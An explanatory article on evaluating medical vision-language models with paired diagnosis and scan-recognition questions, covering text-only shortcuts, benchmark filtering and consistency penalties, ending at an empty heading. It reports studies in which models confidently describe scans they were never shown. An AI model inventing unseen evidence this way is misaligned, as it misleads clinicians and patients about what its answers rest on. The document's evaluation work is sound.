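# Right diagnoses by accident: checking whether a multimodal model recognises the scan it diagnoses

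## The paired check and the terms it needs

A multimodal model, also called a vision-language model, is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. In medicine, developers hope to use such models to draft radiology reports and answer questions about scans. Researchers usually test a model by showing it medical images, asking for the disease and counting the right answers. A paired check adds a second, much easier question about the same image, such as what kind of scan it is, and scores the two answers together.

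In an invented case, a patient has a brain MRI a few hours after an ischaemic stroke, in which a clot blocks an artery. On the type of MRI doctors use for this, the tissue that has lost its blood supply shows up as a bright patch. A tester asks the model for the diagnosis and gets "acute ischaemic stroke", which is right. When the tester then asks what kind of scan this is, the model wrongly answers "CT".

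The second answer casts doubt on the first because the two are inconsistent. On a CT, a bright patch inside the brain usually means fresh blood, while a fresh ischaemic stroke looks slightly dark or doesn't show at all. Anyone who took this image for a CT and reasoned from the bright patch would have diagnosed a bleed, for which the clot-dissolving drugs used in ischaemic stroke are dangerous. So the model may well have reached the right diagnosis some other way, perhaps by a lucky guess, from a hint in the question's wording, or because ischaemic strokes are much more common than bleeds. An answer like this is right by accident, meaning that it is correct but not based on the image evidence that would justify it.

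The mismatch doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right by accident. The bright patch may still have led to the diagnosis, and the model may only have misnamed the scan type. *SQuINTing at VQA Models* (Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues, 2020) raises this possibility for everyday photographs, where a model might use the yellow of a banana to judge it ripe but fail to connect that colour with the word "yellow". Similarly, in medicine, Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, found models that never reported a collapsed lung although their internal activations encoded the finding. Some diagnoses also hardly depend on the scan type. A meningioma, a tumour of the brain's lining, is often a rounded mass against the inside of the skull, a shape visible on both CT and MRI. A model could call such an MRI a CT and still have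 diagnosed the tumour from the right evidence.

### From image and question to answer

*Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design, which works roughly as follows. A network called a vision encoder first turns the image into numerical features. A smaller connecting network converts these features into visual tokens, which have the same form as the pieces of text that a language model works on. A large language model then takes the visual tokens together with the tokens of the question and generates the answer.

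This design doesn't require the model to identify the scan type before it diagnoses the disease. If the tester asks the two questions separately, the language model generates each answer afresh from the same image and different text. It can therefore name the right disease but the wrong scan type, which would be very odd in a radiologist.

An answer is grounded when it depends on the relevant content of the image, so that a different bright patch, or none, would have led to a different answer. A grounded answer can still be wrong, as when a model detects the bright patch but calls it a bleed. A model that answers "ischaemic stroke" to every brain scan will often be right, but its answers are not grounded because they don't depend on what the scan shows.

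### Telling the scans apart

An imaging modality is the technique that produced a medical image. In "multimodal model", a modality is instead a kind of input, image or text. Four imaging modalities matter most here.

An ordinary X-ray image is a flat shadow picture made by passing a beam through the body. Bone comes out white, muscle grey, and fat and watery fluids dark, as GRHealth's *Radiological Imaging* explains. Computed tomography (CT) also sends X-rays through the body, but a computer assembles the measurements into cross-sections, so a CT of the head is a stack of slices instead of one overlapping shadow. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses magnetic fields and radio waves, and Boston University's *Medical imaging* describes its strength as detailed pictures of soft tissue. Ultrasound builds a picture from the echoes of sound waves. The picture tends to look grainy, with solid tissue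 light and empty space dark, as in the fetal image in Oregon State University's *1.5 Medical Imaging*.

Most people could learn to recognise an X-ray or an ultrasound in a few minutes. Brain CT and brain MRI are harder to tell apart because both show grey slices on a black background, but the skull usually distinguishes them. On CT it is a bright white ring around a fairly even grey brain. On MRI it is a dark band, because dense bone gives almost no signal, and the folds and layers of the brain are much clearer. MRI also has several sequences, scanner settings that bring out different tissue properties. For example, fluid is bright on a T2-weighted image and dark on a T1-weighted one. Naming the sequence is therefore harder than naming the modality.

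The strongest general models hardly ever misidentify the modality of a typical brain scan. Salbas and Buyuktoka (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Recognizing Brain MRI Sequences*, gave 130 brain MRI slices to ChatGPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, and all three named the modality correctly every time. They named the sequence correctly for 97.7%, 73.1% and 93.1% of the images respectively, and Claude 4 Opus got all ten susceptibility-weighted images wrong. Every scan was free of disease, so the study has no diagnoses to pair with these answers.

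Older models identified modality less reliably. Salbas and Buyuktoka cite an earlier comparison in which Claude 3 Haiku scored 87% on modality, with some CTs labelled as MRI. *Can GPT-4V(ision) Serve Medical Applications?* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4V, OpenAI's first GPT-4 model with image input, on cases from a public radiology collection. The model usually got the modality right, but it wavered between MRI and CT on one breast scan and mistook a pelvic MRI for a knee MRI. The mistake in the invented stroke case is the simplest kind to explain, but it is no longer the most likely. A paired check of a strong current model will probably need recognition questions harder than "CT or MRI?".

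### What a benchmark score leaves out

Most of what people know about these models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test questions with reference answers. In medical visual question answering, each question is about a medical image and may concern anything from the organ shown to the disease. The answer may be yes or no, a choice from a list, or open-ended. Benchmarks vary enormously in size. *Worse than Random?* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports about 400 questions on 200 images in the test set of VQA-RAD, a hand-built radiology benchmark, and about 400,000 questions on 50,000 images in the test set of PMC-VQA, an automatically generated one.

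The headline result is nearly always accuracy, the share of questions the model answered correctly. It means little without the chance level, the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 50% for yes/no questions and 20% for questions with five options. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s image quiz, which has five options per question, as a test. A small model called BiomedCLIP scored 25.1% on this quiz, barely better than guessing. GPT-4V scored 81.6%, compared with 77.8% for physicians who answered without looking anything up.

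Blind guessing can also do better than the number of options suggests. Of the 6,303 images in ProbMed, the benchmark that Yan and colleagues built, 3,691 are X-rays. If a tester simply asked for the modality of each, a model that always answered "X-ray" would be right 59% of the time without using the image at all. (ProbMed's makers avoid this by asking balanced yes/no questions.)

Even an accuracy well above chance doesn't show whether a model answered both questions about the same image correctly, because each question is scored separately. Suppose a benchmark has 100 images, with a diagnosis question and a modality question for each, and two models both score 80% on both kinds. The first model might get both questions wrong on the same 20 images, so that every correct diagnosis comes with a correct modality. The second might misname the modality on 20 of the images it diagnosed correctly,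 which makes one in four of its correct diagnoses suspect. The published scores would be identical, so a tester could tell the models apart only by matching up the answers image by image.

### The clinician's order of reading

The recognition questions are based on how doctors read scans. According to *MedObvious* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026), clinicians first verify the body part, view, modality, side of the body, orientation and basic integrity of the image, and don't go on to a diagnosis if these checks fail. The paper builds a benchmark around this early stage.

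Each check guards against a particular mistake. The view matters because the heart looks larger on a chest X-ray taken from the front of the body than on one taken from the back. A mirrored image makes a tumour appear in the wrong lung. A blurred or corrupted slice can hide a lesion or mimic one. The modality determines what bright and dark represent, which is what went wrong in the stroke case. *MedEvo* (2026) lists this error among the ways medical reasoning fails: misidentifying the type of scan, the sequence or the phase distorts the reading of features, and the remedy is to verify how the image was acquired before reading them.

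Khan and colleagues state this order as background and don't measure it. A radiologist seldom has to work out the modality, because the request form and the viewing software both give it, and can recognise much of the rest at a glance. But a radiologist who couldn't tell by looking whether the stroke patient's scan was a CT would not be trusted with the diagnosis. Salbas and Buyuktoka apply the same standard to models, arguing that a model that can't recognise the basic structure of an image can't be expected to analyse complex clinical cases reliably.

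That presumption is reasonable, but it assumes that the two skills depend on each other in models as they do in people. Doctors learn to recognise scans before they learn to diagnose from them, whereas a model learns both from the same images and text, in no such order. It might therefore be good at diagnosing from scans but bad at recognising them. Whether such a model deserves the same distrust needs to be tested.

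### Four ways a pair can turn out

A paired check, then, takes a diagnosis question, whose answer is a disease, a grade of disease or a clinical finding, and joins it to one or more recognition questions, which ask about what is plainly in the image. With one of each there are four possible outcomes, a division that Selvaraju and colleagues introduced for questions about everyday photographs. For the stroke patient's MRI they look like this:

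| Outcome | Answer on the disease | Answer on the scan type |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | Ischaemic stroke | MRI |
| Diagnosis only | Ischaemic stroke | CT |
| Recognition only | Brain tumour | MRI |
| Neither | Brain tumour | CT |

A model that reads a scan properly would get both the scan type and the diagnosis right, so two right answers should raise confidence in the diagnosis somewhat. They don't show that the model used the scan type to reach the diagnosis, because it may have recognised an MRI and guessed the stroke.

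Recognition only is the least surprising outcome, since knowing that an image is an MRI is far from knowing what is wrong with the patient. It was also common among early models. *Do LLMs Have ‘the Eye’ for MRI?* cites two studies in which GPT-4V excelled at naming the modality. In one of them, it diagnosed 46% of ischaemic strokes and 56% of brain tumours. If a model nearly always names the modality correctly, almost all of its missed diagnoses count as recognition only.

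When both answers are wrong, the model may have misdiagnosed the scan because it failed to recognise it. In a similar case from the tests by Salbas and Buyuktoka, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook one MRI sequence for another on a normal brain and brought up Susac syndrome, a rare disease of small blood vessels, although nobody had asked for a diagnosis.

The suspect cell is "diagnosis only", where the model names the right disease but gets the recognition question wrong. An ordinary benchmark gives these diagnoses full credit, though they are the most likely to be right by accident. Selvaraju and colleagues think such pairs are more likely to come from chance or a spurious cue, but they allow that the model may have used evidence the recognition question didn't cover. In their example of a ripe banana, that evidence might be black spots on the skin.

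There is some evidence that medical models can reach the right diagnosis without recognising what the image shows. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4V describe each quiz image before answering, and physicians graded the descriptions. They found flaws in the descriptions for 27.2% of the questions that the model answered correctly. In one case, it correctly chose malignant syphilis but failed to recognise that two skin lesions, pictured from different angles, came from the same disease. This is not quite a paired check, because the physicians were judging free descriptions, and some of the flaws were minor. The grading was also partly subjective, and where a second physician graded the same descriptions, the two agreed only moderately. Still, 27.2% is a high rate for a model that matched physicians on accuracy.

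To do better than this, a tester has to know which recognition questions to ask, how to put them to the model, and how many mismatches to expect from luck alone. Interpreting the result is harder, because a diagnosis in the suspect cell may be a guess or a sound reading with the wrong label on the scan, and the tester can't tell which from the pair alone.

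## How a model can name the disease without recognising the scan

The model in the stroke case could have guessed "acute ischaemic stroke" by luck, defaulted to it, or inferred it from the text around the image, from an image feature unrelated to the disease, or from the bright patch itself. In each case it can name the right disease and the wrong scan type, but it has read the scan only if it based the diagnosis on the bright patch.

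### Luck and habit

A model guessing among five diagnoses will be right more than 20% of the time if it can rule out implausible options. For example, if the options for a brain scan include a broken wrist, a model that rules it out and guesses among the other four will be right 25% of the time on average.

A habit is a fixed answer that a model gives whatever the image shows. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case from a test of several AI systems on 2,548 yes/no questions about chest X-rays. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical multimodal model, answered yes whenever it gave an answer. Its overall accuracy was 47.9%, close to chance. But 452 of the questions came from a collection in which the finding is always present, so always answering yes scores 100% on them.

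On the same 452 questions, MedGemma-27B-text, a language model that received no images, scored 91.8%. It answered yes to nearly every question about a finding. Its score was 4.5 percentage points higher than that of Gemma-4-26B, a multimodal model whose answers did depend on the X-rays.

Balanced accuracy reveals this kind of pattern. It averages the model's accuracy on images where the finding is present and its accuracy on images where the finding is absent. A model that always answers yes gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, however many of the images show disease.

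### Cues in the text

The question may come with a history that points to the answer. Suppose the stroke question begins, "A 74-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat suddenly can't speak or move his right arm." Some irregular heartbeats can cause clots that travel to the brain, so a doctor would expect an ischaemic stroke before looking at the scan.

The answer options can also reveal the right answer. If four of them are two words long and the fifth is "acute ischaemic stroke in the territory of the left middle cerebral artery", a student who knows no medicine might pick the long one, because exam writers tend to word the right answer most carefully. A cue like this is a shortcut, meaning it predicts the right answer without the evidence the question is supposed to be about.

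Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, measured how far each part of a question goes by itself. They took 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six medical collections and gave each one to the models in four versions. The text-only version drops the image, and the options-only version drops the question as well. These are the averages for 13 configurations of openly available models:

| What the model received | Accuracy |
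|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63% |
| Question and options (text-only) | 53.96% |
| Image and options | 43.84% |
| Options only | 29.71% |

Random guessing would score roughly 20%, depending on the collection, so the options alone raised the score about ten points above chance. Adding the image to the full text raised the score by less than nine points.

The text-only figure reflects both medical reasoning from the history and exam tricks. To isolate the tricks, Wang and colleagues took 306 questions in which the right option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite a wrong option in each to even out the wording, leaving the image, the question and the right answer unchanged. Accuracy fell by 6.58 points. The models chose the rewritten option 9.47 points more often and the other wrong options slightly less often. If the edits had only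 made the questions harder, the errors should have spread more evenly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rewritten options may also have become more plausible in other ways.

Other wording cues had smaller effects. Accuracy fell by 4.77 points when the right option was no longer the only one with a phrase about location or direction, and by 3.50 points when wrong options no longer contained words like "never" and "only" that had made them easy to dismiss.

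### Marks and patterns in the image

A model's answer can depend on the image without depending on any sign of the disease. If most of the stroke scans in its training data came from one hospital, whose scanner prints a code in the corner, the model could learn to link the code with strokes. It would then do well on new scans from that hospital and badly on scans from elsewhere. It could do this without being able to recognise a stroke or an MRI.

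Lotfinia and colleagues cite earlier work in which image classifiers picked up on scanner artefacts and on traces of the imaging process that happened to correlate with the disease. Benchmark images also carry marks added later. Wang and colleagues' automatic screening of 13,940 images flagged 4,970 drawn marks or overlays, such as arrows and circles, and 5,645 pieces of leftover text. Most are harmless. The screening found only 65 cases in which the text was likely to reveal the answer or narrow it down a lot.

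An arrow pointing at a lesion shows the model where to look, so the model has less to find on its own. But when Wang and colleagues erased such hints from 200 images, scores fell by less than four points even for the models most affected, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Some other models often mentioned the marks in their explanations but scored almost as well without them.

### Reading the image without the word for it

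In the remaining case, the model diagnoses the stroke from the bright patch but fails to connect this kind of image with the word "MRI". A classifier that Lotfinia and colleagues included for comparison works a bit like this, although it is not a multimodal model. It runs a chest X-ray through a vision encoder called RAD-DINO and gives a yes or no for each finding. It has no language, so it can't name a modality, but its balanced accuracy on questions about findings was 68.5%, higher than that of any multimodal model in the study.

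When the researchers replaced every X-ray with a photograph of a cat, the classifier still reported the finding in 84% of cases. So a system can get real diagnostic information from X-rays without being able to recognise one. Some of the classifier's score may still come from scanner traces, because a classifier like this learns whatever predicts the label.

A correct diagnosis is accidental when it comes from a lucky guess, a fixed habit, the length of an answer option or a scanner code. It is not accidental when the model bases it on the bright patch, even if the model then calls the scan a CT. A correct diagnosis based on the history alone is harder to classify. It is a sensible inference about the patient, but it is right about this scan only by accident, because the model would have given the same answer if the scan had shown a bleed.

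### How far text alone goes

Models often answer questions about images they haven't been given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) use the word "mirage" for an answer that describes a non-existent image without any sign of doubt. They wrote 200 questions about images and put them, without any images, to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average, and most did so 90% to 100% of the time when given a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence.

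One of these mirages resembles the stroke case. Gemini 3 Pro was asked to check "this MRI scan" for a fresh stroke, but there was no scan. It described a diffusion-weighted image, the type of MRI on which fresh strokes are bright, with a large bright area in the left half of the brain, and diagnosed an acute stroke. If there had been a scan showing a stroke, the model would have named both the disease and the scan type correctly without using the image.

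To measure how much of a benchmark score could arise in this way, Asadi and colleagues define a mirage score:

mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%

A model that gets 60% with the images and 45% without them has a mirage score of 75%. The researchers tested four models on six benchmarks, three of them medical: VQA-RAD, MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level exam questions). The average was 70–80% for each model and ranged from 60% to 99% by benchmark, with the medical ones towards the top. The paper shows the separate results for VQA-RAD and for Claude Opus 4.5 only in charts. For the other combinations, its counts of correct answers give these scores:

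| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% |

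Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy with images and the lowest without them. On MicroVQA, it got 32.1% without images and gained another 36.7 points with them, which contradicts the paper's claim that every model's accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them.

Guessing alone can also produce mirage scores well above zero. Both benchmarks in the table have five options per question, so a model that scores 65% with images would get a mirage score of 31% by guessing. On yes/no questions like those Asadi and colleagues took from VQA-RAD, a model that scores 70% with images would get a mirage score of 71% by guessing. A very high mirage score on a yes/no benchmark is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

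GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks tested when it was told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the image was removed without comment. Asadi and colleagues think that a model which behaves as if it had an image draws on patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess, but they haven't checked this inside the model. A tester who announces that the image is gone may therefore underestimate how well the model can answer from the text alone.

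The researchers trained a small language model with no image input on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with all the images removed. On held-out test questions, it beat the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. So the benchmark's wording contains enough patterns for a model to answer without the X-rays. This doesn't show whether the multimodal models used those patterns, since the small model had 100,000 examples to learn them from.

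### Removing images and changing the wrong options

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from two medical journals' quizzes, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) image quiz and a similar one from *JAMA*. They also had clinicians pick out 175 NEJM questions that nobody should be able to answer from the text, which might be no more than "What is the diagnosis?" Each cell below gives accuracy with the image, then without it:

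| Model | NEJM | JAMA | 175 image-dependent questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% / 67.6% | 86.6% / 82.9% | 66.3% / 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 65.0% | 84.8% / 74.9% | 67.4% / 37.1% |
| o3 | 80.9% / 67.0% | 84.8% / 82.7% | 61.7% / 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% / 66.5% | 80.5% / 78.4% | 58.9% / 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% / 37.3% | 69.9% / 68.9% | 46.3% / 3.4% |

The *JAMA* result is less damning than it looks, because clinicians who rated the benchmarks for Gu and colleagues judged the *JAMA* questions mostly answerable from the text. A good doctor might also do well without the images. The results on the 175 questions are more worrying. The clinicians saw no clues in the text, yet four of the five models scored between 33% and 38%, compared with 20% for chance. GPT-4o usually refused to answer, as a careful doctor would, and so scored 3.4%.

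The answer options seem to explain much of the model's accuracy without the image. Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 33.1% when one option was replaced, and to 20.0%, exactly chance, when all four were. With the image, replacing all four made the questions much easier, and accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9%.

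Without the image, GPT-5 needed the original set of options to do better than chance. It may have memorised some of the questions, since many of them are online with their answers. It may also be able to infer the answer from the options, because exam writers often choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, so the right one can be the option that has most in common with the rest. Shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's score without the image by 5.7 points, which is consistent with memorised questions or a preference for certain positions.

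Gu and colleagues also replaced one distractor with the word "Unknown", arguably the best answer when there is no image. Accuracy without the image rose for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini but fell for o3. The models whose scores rose can't have chosen "Unknown" very often.

All of these tests show what a model can do without the image. As Lotfinia and colleagues point out, these tests don't show whether a correct answer given with the image present depended on the evidence in it. GPT-5 might answer from the text only when it can't use the image. To find out, a tester has to change the image while keeping the question the same.

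### Filtering out the easy questions

One remedy is to keep only the questions that models can't answer without the image. Wang and colleagues filtered and repaired questions from three collections to build a set of 1,000, also called MedQA-MM. Text-only accuracy on this set is 5.21%, and options-only accuracy is 12.33%. Both are below what guessing would score on most of these questions, presumably because the filtering removed questions that models had guessed correctly by luck, along with those that had real shortcuts.

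With everything supplied, the models average only 26.59% on this set. This score is not a reliable measure of their true ability to read medical images, because the selection also favoured difficult questions, and Wang and colleagues attributed 29 of the 70 errors they classified mainly to problems with the question or the data.

Asadi and colleagues use a blunter filter, dropping every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed 77% of MicroVQA and 74% of MedXpertQA-MM. Luck must account for a good part of these removals. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), so the filter would remove nearly half the questions even if the text contained no clues.

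The MicroVQA questions left after filtering were ones that all three models had got wrong from the text alone. On these, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, which is worse than guessing. Perhaps the text pointed to a wrong answer and the image seldom changed GPT-5.1's answer.

Abbasi, Nerrise and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent shortcuts in *NeuroQA*, a benchmark of about 57,000 questions on 3D brain MRI, by balancing the answers. Before the balancing, always giving the most common answer to each type of question would have scored over 80% on the yes/no and multiple-choice questions. Afterwards, that strategy scored 44.6%, against 39.5% for random guessing. On six other public benchmarks, accuracy without images was 13 to 29 points above chance.

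On the benchmark's public test questions, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 47.5%, slightly below the 49.4% it would have got by always giving the most common answer. But two doctors averaged only 48.9% on a sample of 100 questions. Many of the reference answers come from software measurements or clinical assessments that nobody could reproduce by looking at the scan. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model can't read an MRI.

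### What training on diagnoses might teach

Suppose developers train a model on scans labelled only with the final diagnosis. Training makes the recorded diagnosis more probable by lowering −log p(d | x, q), where x is the image, q the question and d the diagnosis. The modality doesn't appear in this formula, so training rewards recognising it only if that helps to predict d.

If every stroke scan in the training data is the same type of MRI, recognising the scan type doesn't help the model diagnose stroke. It can link "bright patch" directly to "stroke" without using the fact that the scan is an MRI. If the data also includes CTs, on which a bright patch usually means a bleed, the model has to tell the two kinds of scan apart. But it never has to produce the words "CT" or "MRI", so it could treat the scans differently and be unable to name either. It would then fail a recognition question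 about a distinction it uses.

This is a hypothesis. The X-ray classifier shows that a model can link a pattern directly to a label, but multimodal models also learn from captions and reports, which often name the modality. The uneven scores of CheXagent, a model specialised in chest X-rays, might fit the hypothesis, but comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of their training. A proper test would be to train two copies of one model on the same scans, one with diagnoses only and one with modality labels as well, and compare their answers. None of the studies described here does that.

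Asadi and colleagues instead suspect that models learn to ignore the image because the text is often enough to predict the answer. They haven't tested this with controlled training either. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, which compares differently trained models on four medical benchmarks, contains a hint of it. A model trained with images by reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers) had the highest accuracy, 58.8%, but the lowest sensitivity to the image. Another model, trained on text alone, was given a chest X-ray with a question about the liver. It recognised the scan and noted that a chest X-ray isn't suited to judging the liver, but still described the liver as normal.

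### Doctors use the history too

A natural objection is that using the text is good medicine. Radiologists read the request form and legitimately take a patient's age into account. A model that gets 83% on *JAMA*'s cases without the images may just be good at reasoning from symptoms.

Wang and colleagues judge clinical context question by question rather than treating it as a flaw in itself, because the same detail can be necessary evidence in one question and give away the answer in another. A useful test is whether a cue would be available for a new patient before anyone knew the diagnosis. Age, symptoms and an irregular heartbeat would be available, but the length of an answer option and the name of the benchmark would not. Asadi and colleagues found that mentioning the benchmark's name in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy.

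Some cues are real evidence of a disease but appear only after treatment has begun. Doctors treat many collapsed lungs by putting a tube into the chest, and the tube is easy to see on an X-ray. A model that learned to diagnose collapsed lungs from the tube would do well on treated patients and miss the untreated ones, who need the diagnosis most. Such shortcuts seem to be uncommon in benchmarks. Of 1,347 candidates with tubes, implants or other traces of treatment, Wang and colleagues confirmed 9 as shortcuts and called 48 borderline.

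Even a legitimate history can't replace the scan. The doctor who sent the stroke patient for an MRI already knew about the irregular heartbeat and the paralysed arm, but needed the scan to tell whether the cause was a clot or a bleed, since either can produce the same symptoms. A model that answers from the history will say "ischaemic stroke" and usually be right, but it will miss every bleed.

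## Choosing the recognition questions

A wrong answer to a recognition question may contradict the diagnosis, cast doubt on it or hardly matter, depending on how the two answers are related. A tester should work out this relation before choosing a question.

### Implied, needed or merely easier

Some diagnoses logically imply the answer to a recognition question. For example, a patient with a fractured shinbone has at least one broken bone. If a model diagnoses a fractured shinbone but answers that no bone is broken, the two answers contradict each other, so at least one must be wrong.

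In the stroke case, the patient could have had both an ischaemic stroke and a CT, since hospitals use CT and MRI for strokes. The model's two answers conflict only because the bright patch, if seen on a CT, would suggest a bleed. The scan type is a prerequisite here, meaning a recognition answer that is needed to reach the diagnosis by sound reasoning. An implied answer is the strictest kind of prerequisite, because the diagnosis can't be right if the implied answer is false.

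Other recognition questions are just easier than the diagnosis. *MedBLINK* (Bigverdi, Ikezogwo and colleagues, 2025) asked models whether a chest X-ray came from a child or an adult. A model could get this wrong and still diagnose a broken rib from the right evidence. The mistake would be a reason to trust the model less in general, but it would have little bearing on the rib diagnosis.

Recognising the modality is nearly always either needed for the diagnosis or merely easier than making it, so a wrong modality answer can raise doubt about a diagnosis but can't refute it. It is needed for the stroke and closer to merely easier for a meningioma, which looks similar on CT and MRI. One exception is when a model reports "restricted diffusion", which only MRI can show, and then calls the image a CT, because the two answers contradict each other.

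It also matters which wrong answer the model gives. Mistaking the stroke patient's scan for a T2-weighted MRI would be less worrying than mistaking it for a CT, because many strokes are bright on T2-weighted images too.

A model that fails both an easy question and a hard one may have failed them for different reasons. In *RadSight*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied models that overlooked abnormalities when writing CT reports. They gave the models simpler questions, first about whether a given disease was present and then about the lesion's location, size and shape, and the models still made mistakes. They conclude that the reports are bad because the models perceive lesions poorly. This is plausible, but a doctor can spot a tumour and misjudge its size, so errors about size wouldn't explain a missed tumour.

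### Macular oedema, where the grade follows a rule

Diabetic macular oedema is a build-up of fluid in the macula, the central part of the retina, and it blurs the patient's vision. Doctors can grade the risk from a photograph of the back of the eye by looking for hard exudates, yellowish deposits that leaking blood vessels leave behind. The grade depends only on where these are:

| Grade | Location of hard exudates | Any in the image? | Any in the macula? |
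|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No | No |
| 1 | Only outside the macular region | Yes | No |
| 2 | Within the macular region | Yes | Yes |

The macular region is a circle around the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. Its radius equals the diameter of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Each grade implies the answers to both questions, and the two answers together determine the grade. A model that gives an eye grade 0 but reports exudates in it has made a mistake, whatever the eye looks like. These implications hold for the grade, not the disease itself, because fluid can collect in the macula without exudates.

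In *Consistency-preserving Visual Question Answering in Medical Imaging*, Tascon-Morales, Márquez-Neila and Sznitman (2022) built a test around this rule from 679 photographs. Their main questions ask for the grade. Their sub-questions ask whether there are hard exudates in the whole image, in the macula or in a particular circular region. For region questions, they blacked out everything outside the circle. The test set has 1,311 questions, including about 130 main questions and 600 sub-questions. The rest don't belong to any main question. The model, a small network they trained for this task, chose its answers from a fixed list.

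They measured consistency in two ways:

- C1 takes the sub-questions whose main question the model got right, and gives the share of them that it also got right.
- C2 takes the main questions whose sub-questions the model all got right, and gives the share of them that it also got right.

C1 falls when the model gives the right grade but answers the exudate question wrongly, the suspect "diagnosis only" outcome. C2 falls when the model answers the exudate question correctly but gives the wrong grade.

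To make the model more consistent, they added a penalty during training. Let H = −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. H is close to 0 for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. For each main question and sub-question about the same image,

penalty = H(sub) × max(0, γ − H(main))

where γ is a threshold, here 1. Suppose the model gives the right grade a probability of 0.9 and the right answer about exudates only 0.2. Then H(main) is 0.11, H(sub) is 1.61 and the penalty is about 1.4. If the model gives the right grade a probability of only 0.3, H(main) is 1.20, which is above the threshold, and the penalty is zero. A model could therefore avoid the penalty by getting more grades wrong, so it is important to check the accuracy as well. These are averages over ten trained copies of the model:

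| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on grade | 80.23% | 80.69% |
| Accuracy on whole-image questions | 83.13% | 84.96% |
| Accuracy on macula questions | 87.18% | 87.18% |
| Accuracy on region questions | 80.58% | 83.16% |
| C1 | 89.21% | 94.20% |
| C2 | 96.92% | 98.12% |

The penalty made the model's answers agree better, raising C1 by five points. Grade accuracy rose by only 0.46 points, which is less than one question out of 130, so the model was about as good at grading as before.

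Even with a C1 of 94.20%, many diagnoses could be suspect. There are about 4.6 sub-questions for each main question, so if each error were on a different image, roughly a quarter of the correct grades would come with a wrong answer about exudates. A high C1 also doesn't show that the model based its grades on the exudates, since a model that answered "grade 0" and "no exudates" for every eye would have a C1 of 100%.

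Blacking out the surroundings may also have made the region questions a little harder. *Localized Questions in Medical Visual Question Answering* (Tascon-Morales, Márquez-Neila and Sznitman, 2023) compared ways of pointing to a region. Accuracy on region questions was 81.5% with the surroundings blacked out, 83.5% with an outline drawn on the full photograph, and 84.2% with a new design that processes the whole image before narrowing down to the region.

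### Contradictions without an answer key

C1 counts a contradiction only if the grade is right. In *Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency* (Tascon-Morales, Márquez-Neila and Sznitman, 2023), the same group removed this condition. They turn each question and answer into a statement, so "What is the grade?" with the answer "2" becomes "the grade is 2". This statement implies "there are exudates in the macula", so the first is sufficient for the second, and the second is necessary for the first. Two statements can also be equivalent or unrelated. A model is inconsistent if it accepts the sufficient statement and rejects the necessary one, regardless of whether either is true.

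A tester can therefore look for contradictions between a model's answers about an image that nobody has labelled. This check misses wrong answers that agree with each other, such as when a model gives a healthy eye grade 2 and reports exudates in the macula.

A new training penalty based on this definition brought consistency on the eye photographs to 95.78%, compared with 94.20% for the 2022 penalty. The difference is smaller than the usual variation between trained copies, and grade accuracy was slightly lower, at 80.15%.

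The group also showed that a model's answers can become more consistent but less accurate. On everyday photographs, they took each contradictory pair of answers from a model called LXMERT and reversed the second answer. Because a contradiction doesn't reveal which answer is wrong, this could replace a right answer with a wrong one. Consistency rose from 76.24% to 87.56%, while accuracy fell from 75.10% to 65.82%.

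People had written the sub-questions for those photographs to go with each main question, but 12% of the 2,000 pairs that the group labelled by hand for training had no logical relation. A sub-question may therefore seem relevant to its writer without following logically from the main question.

### Asking the questions that matter

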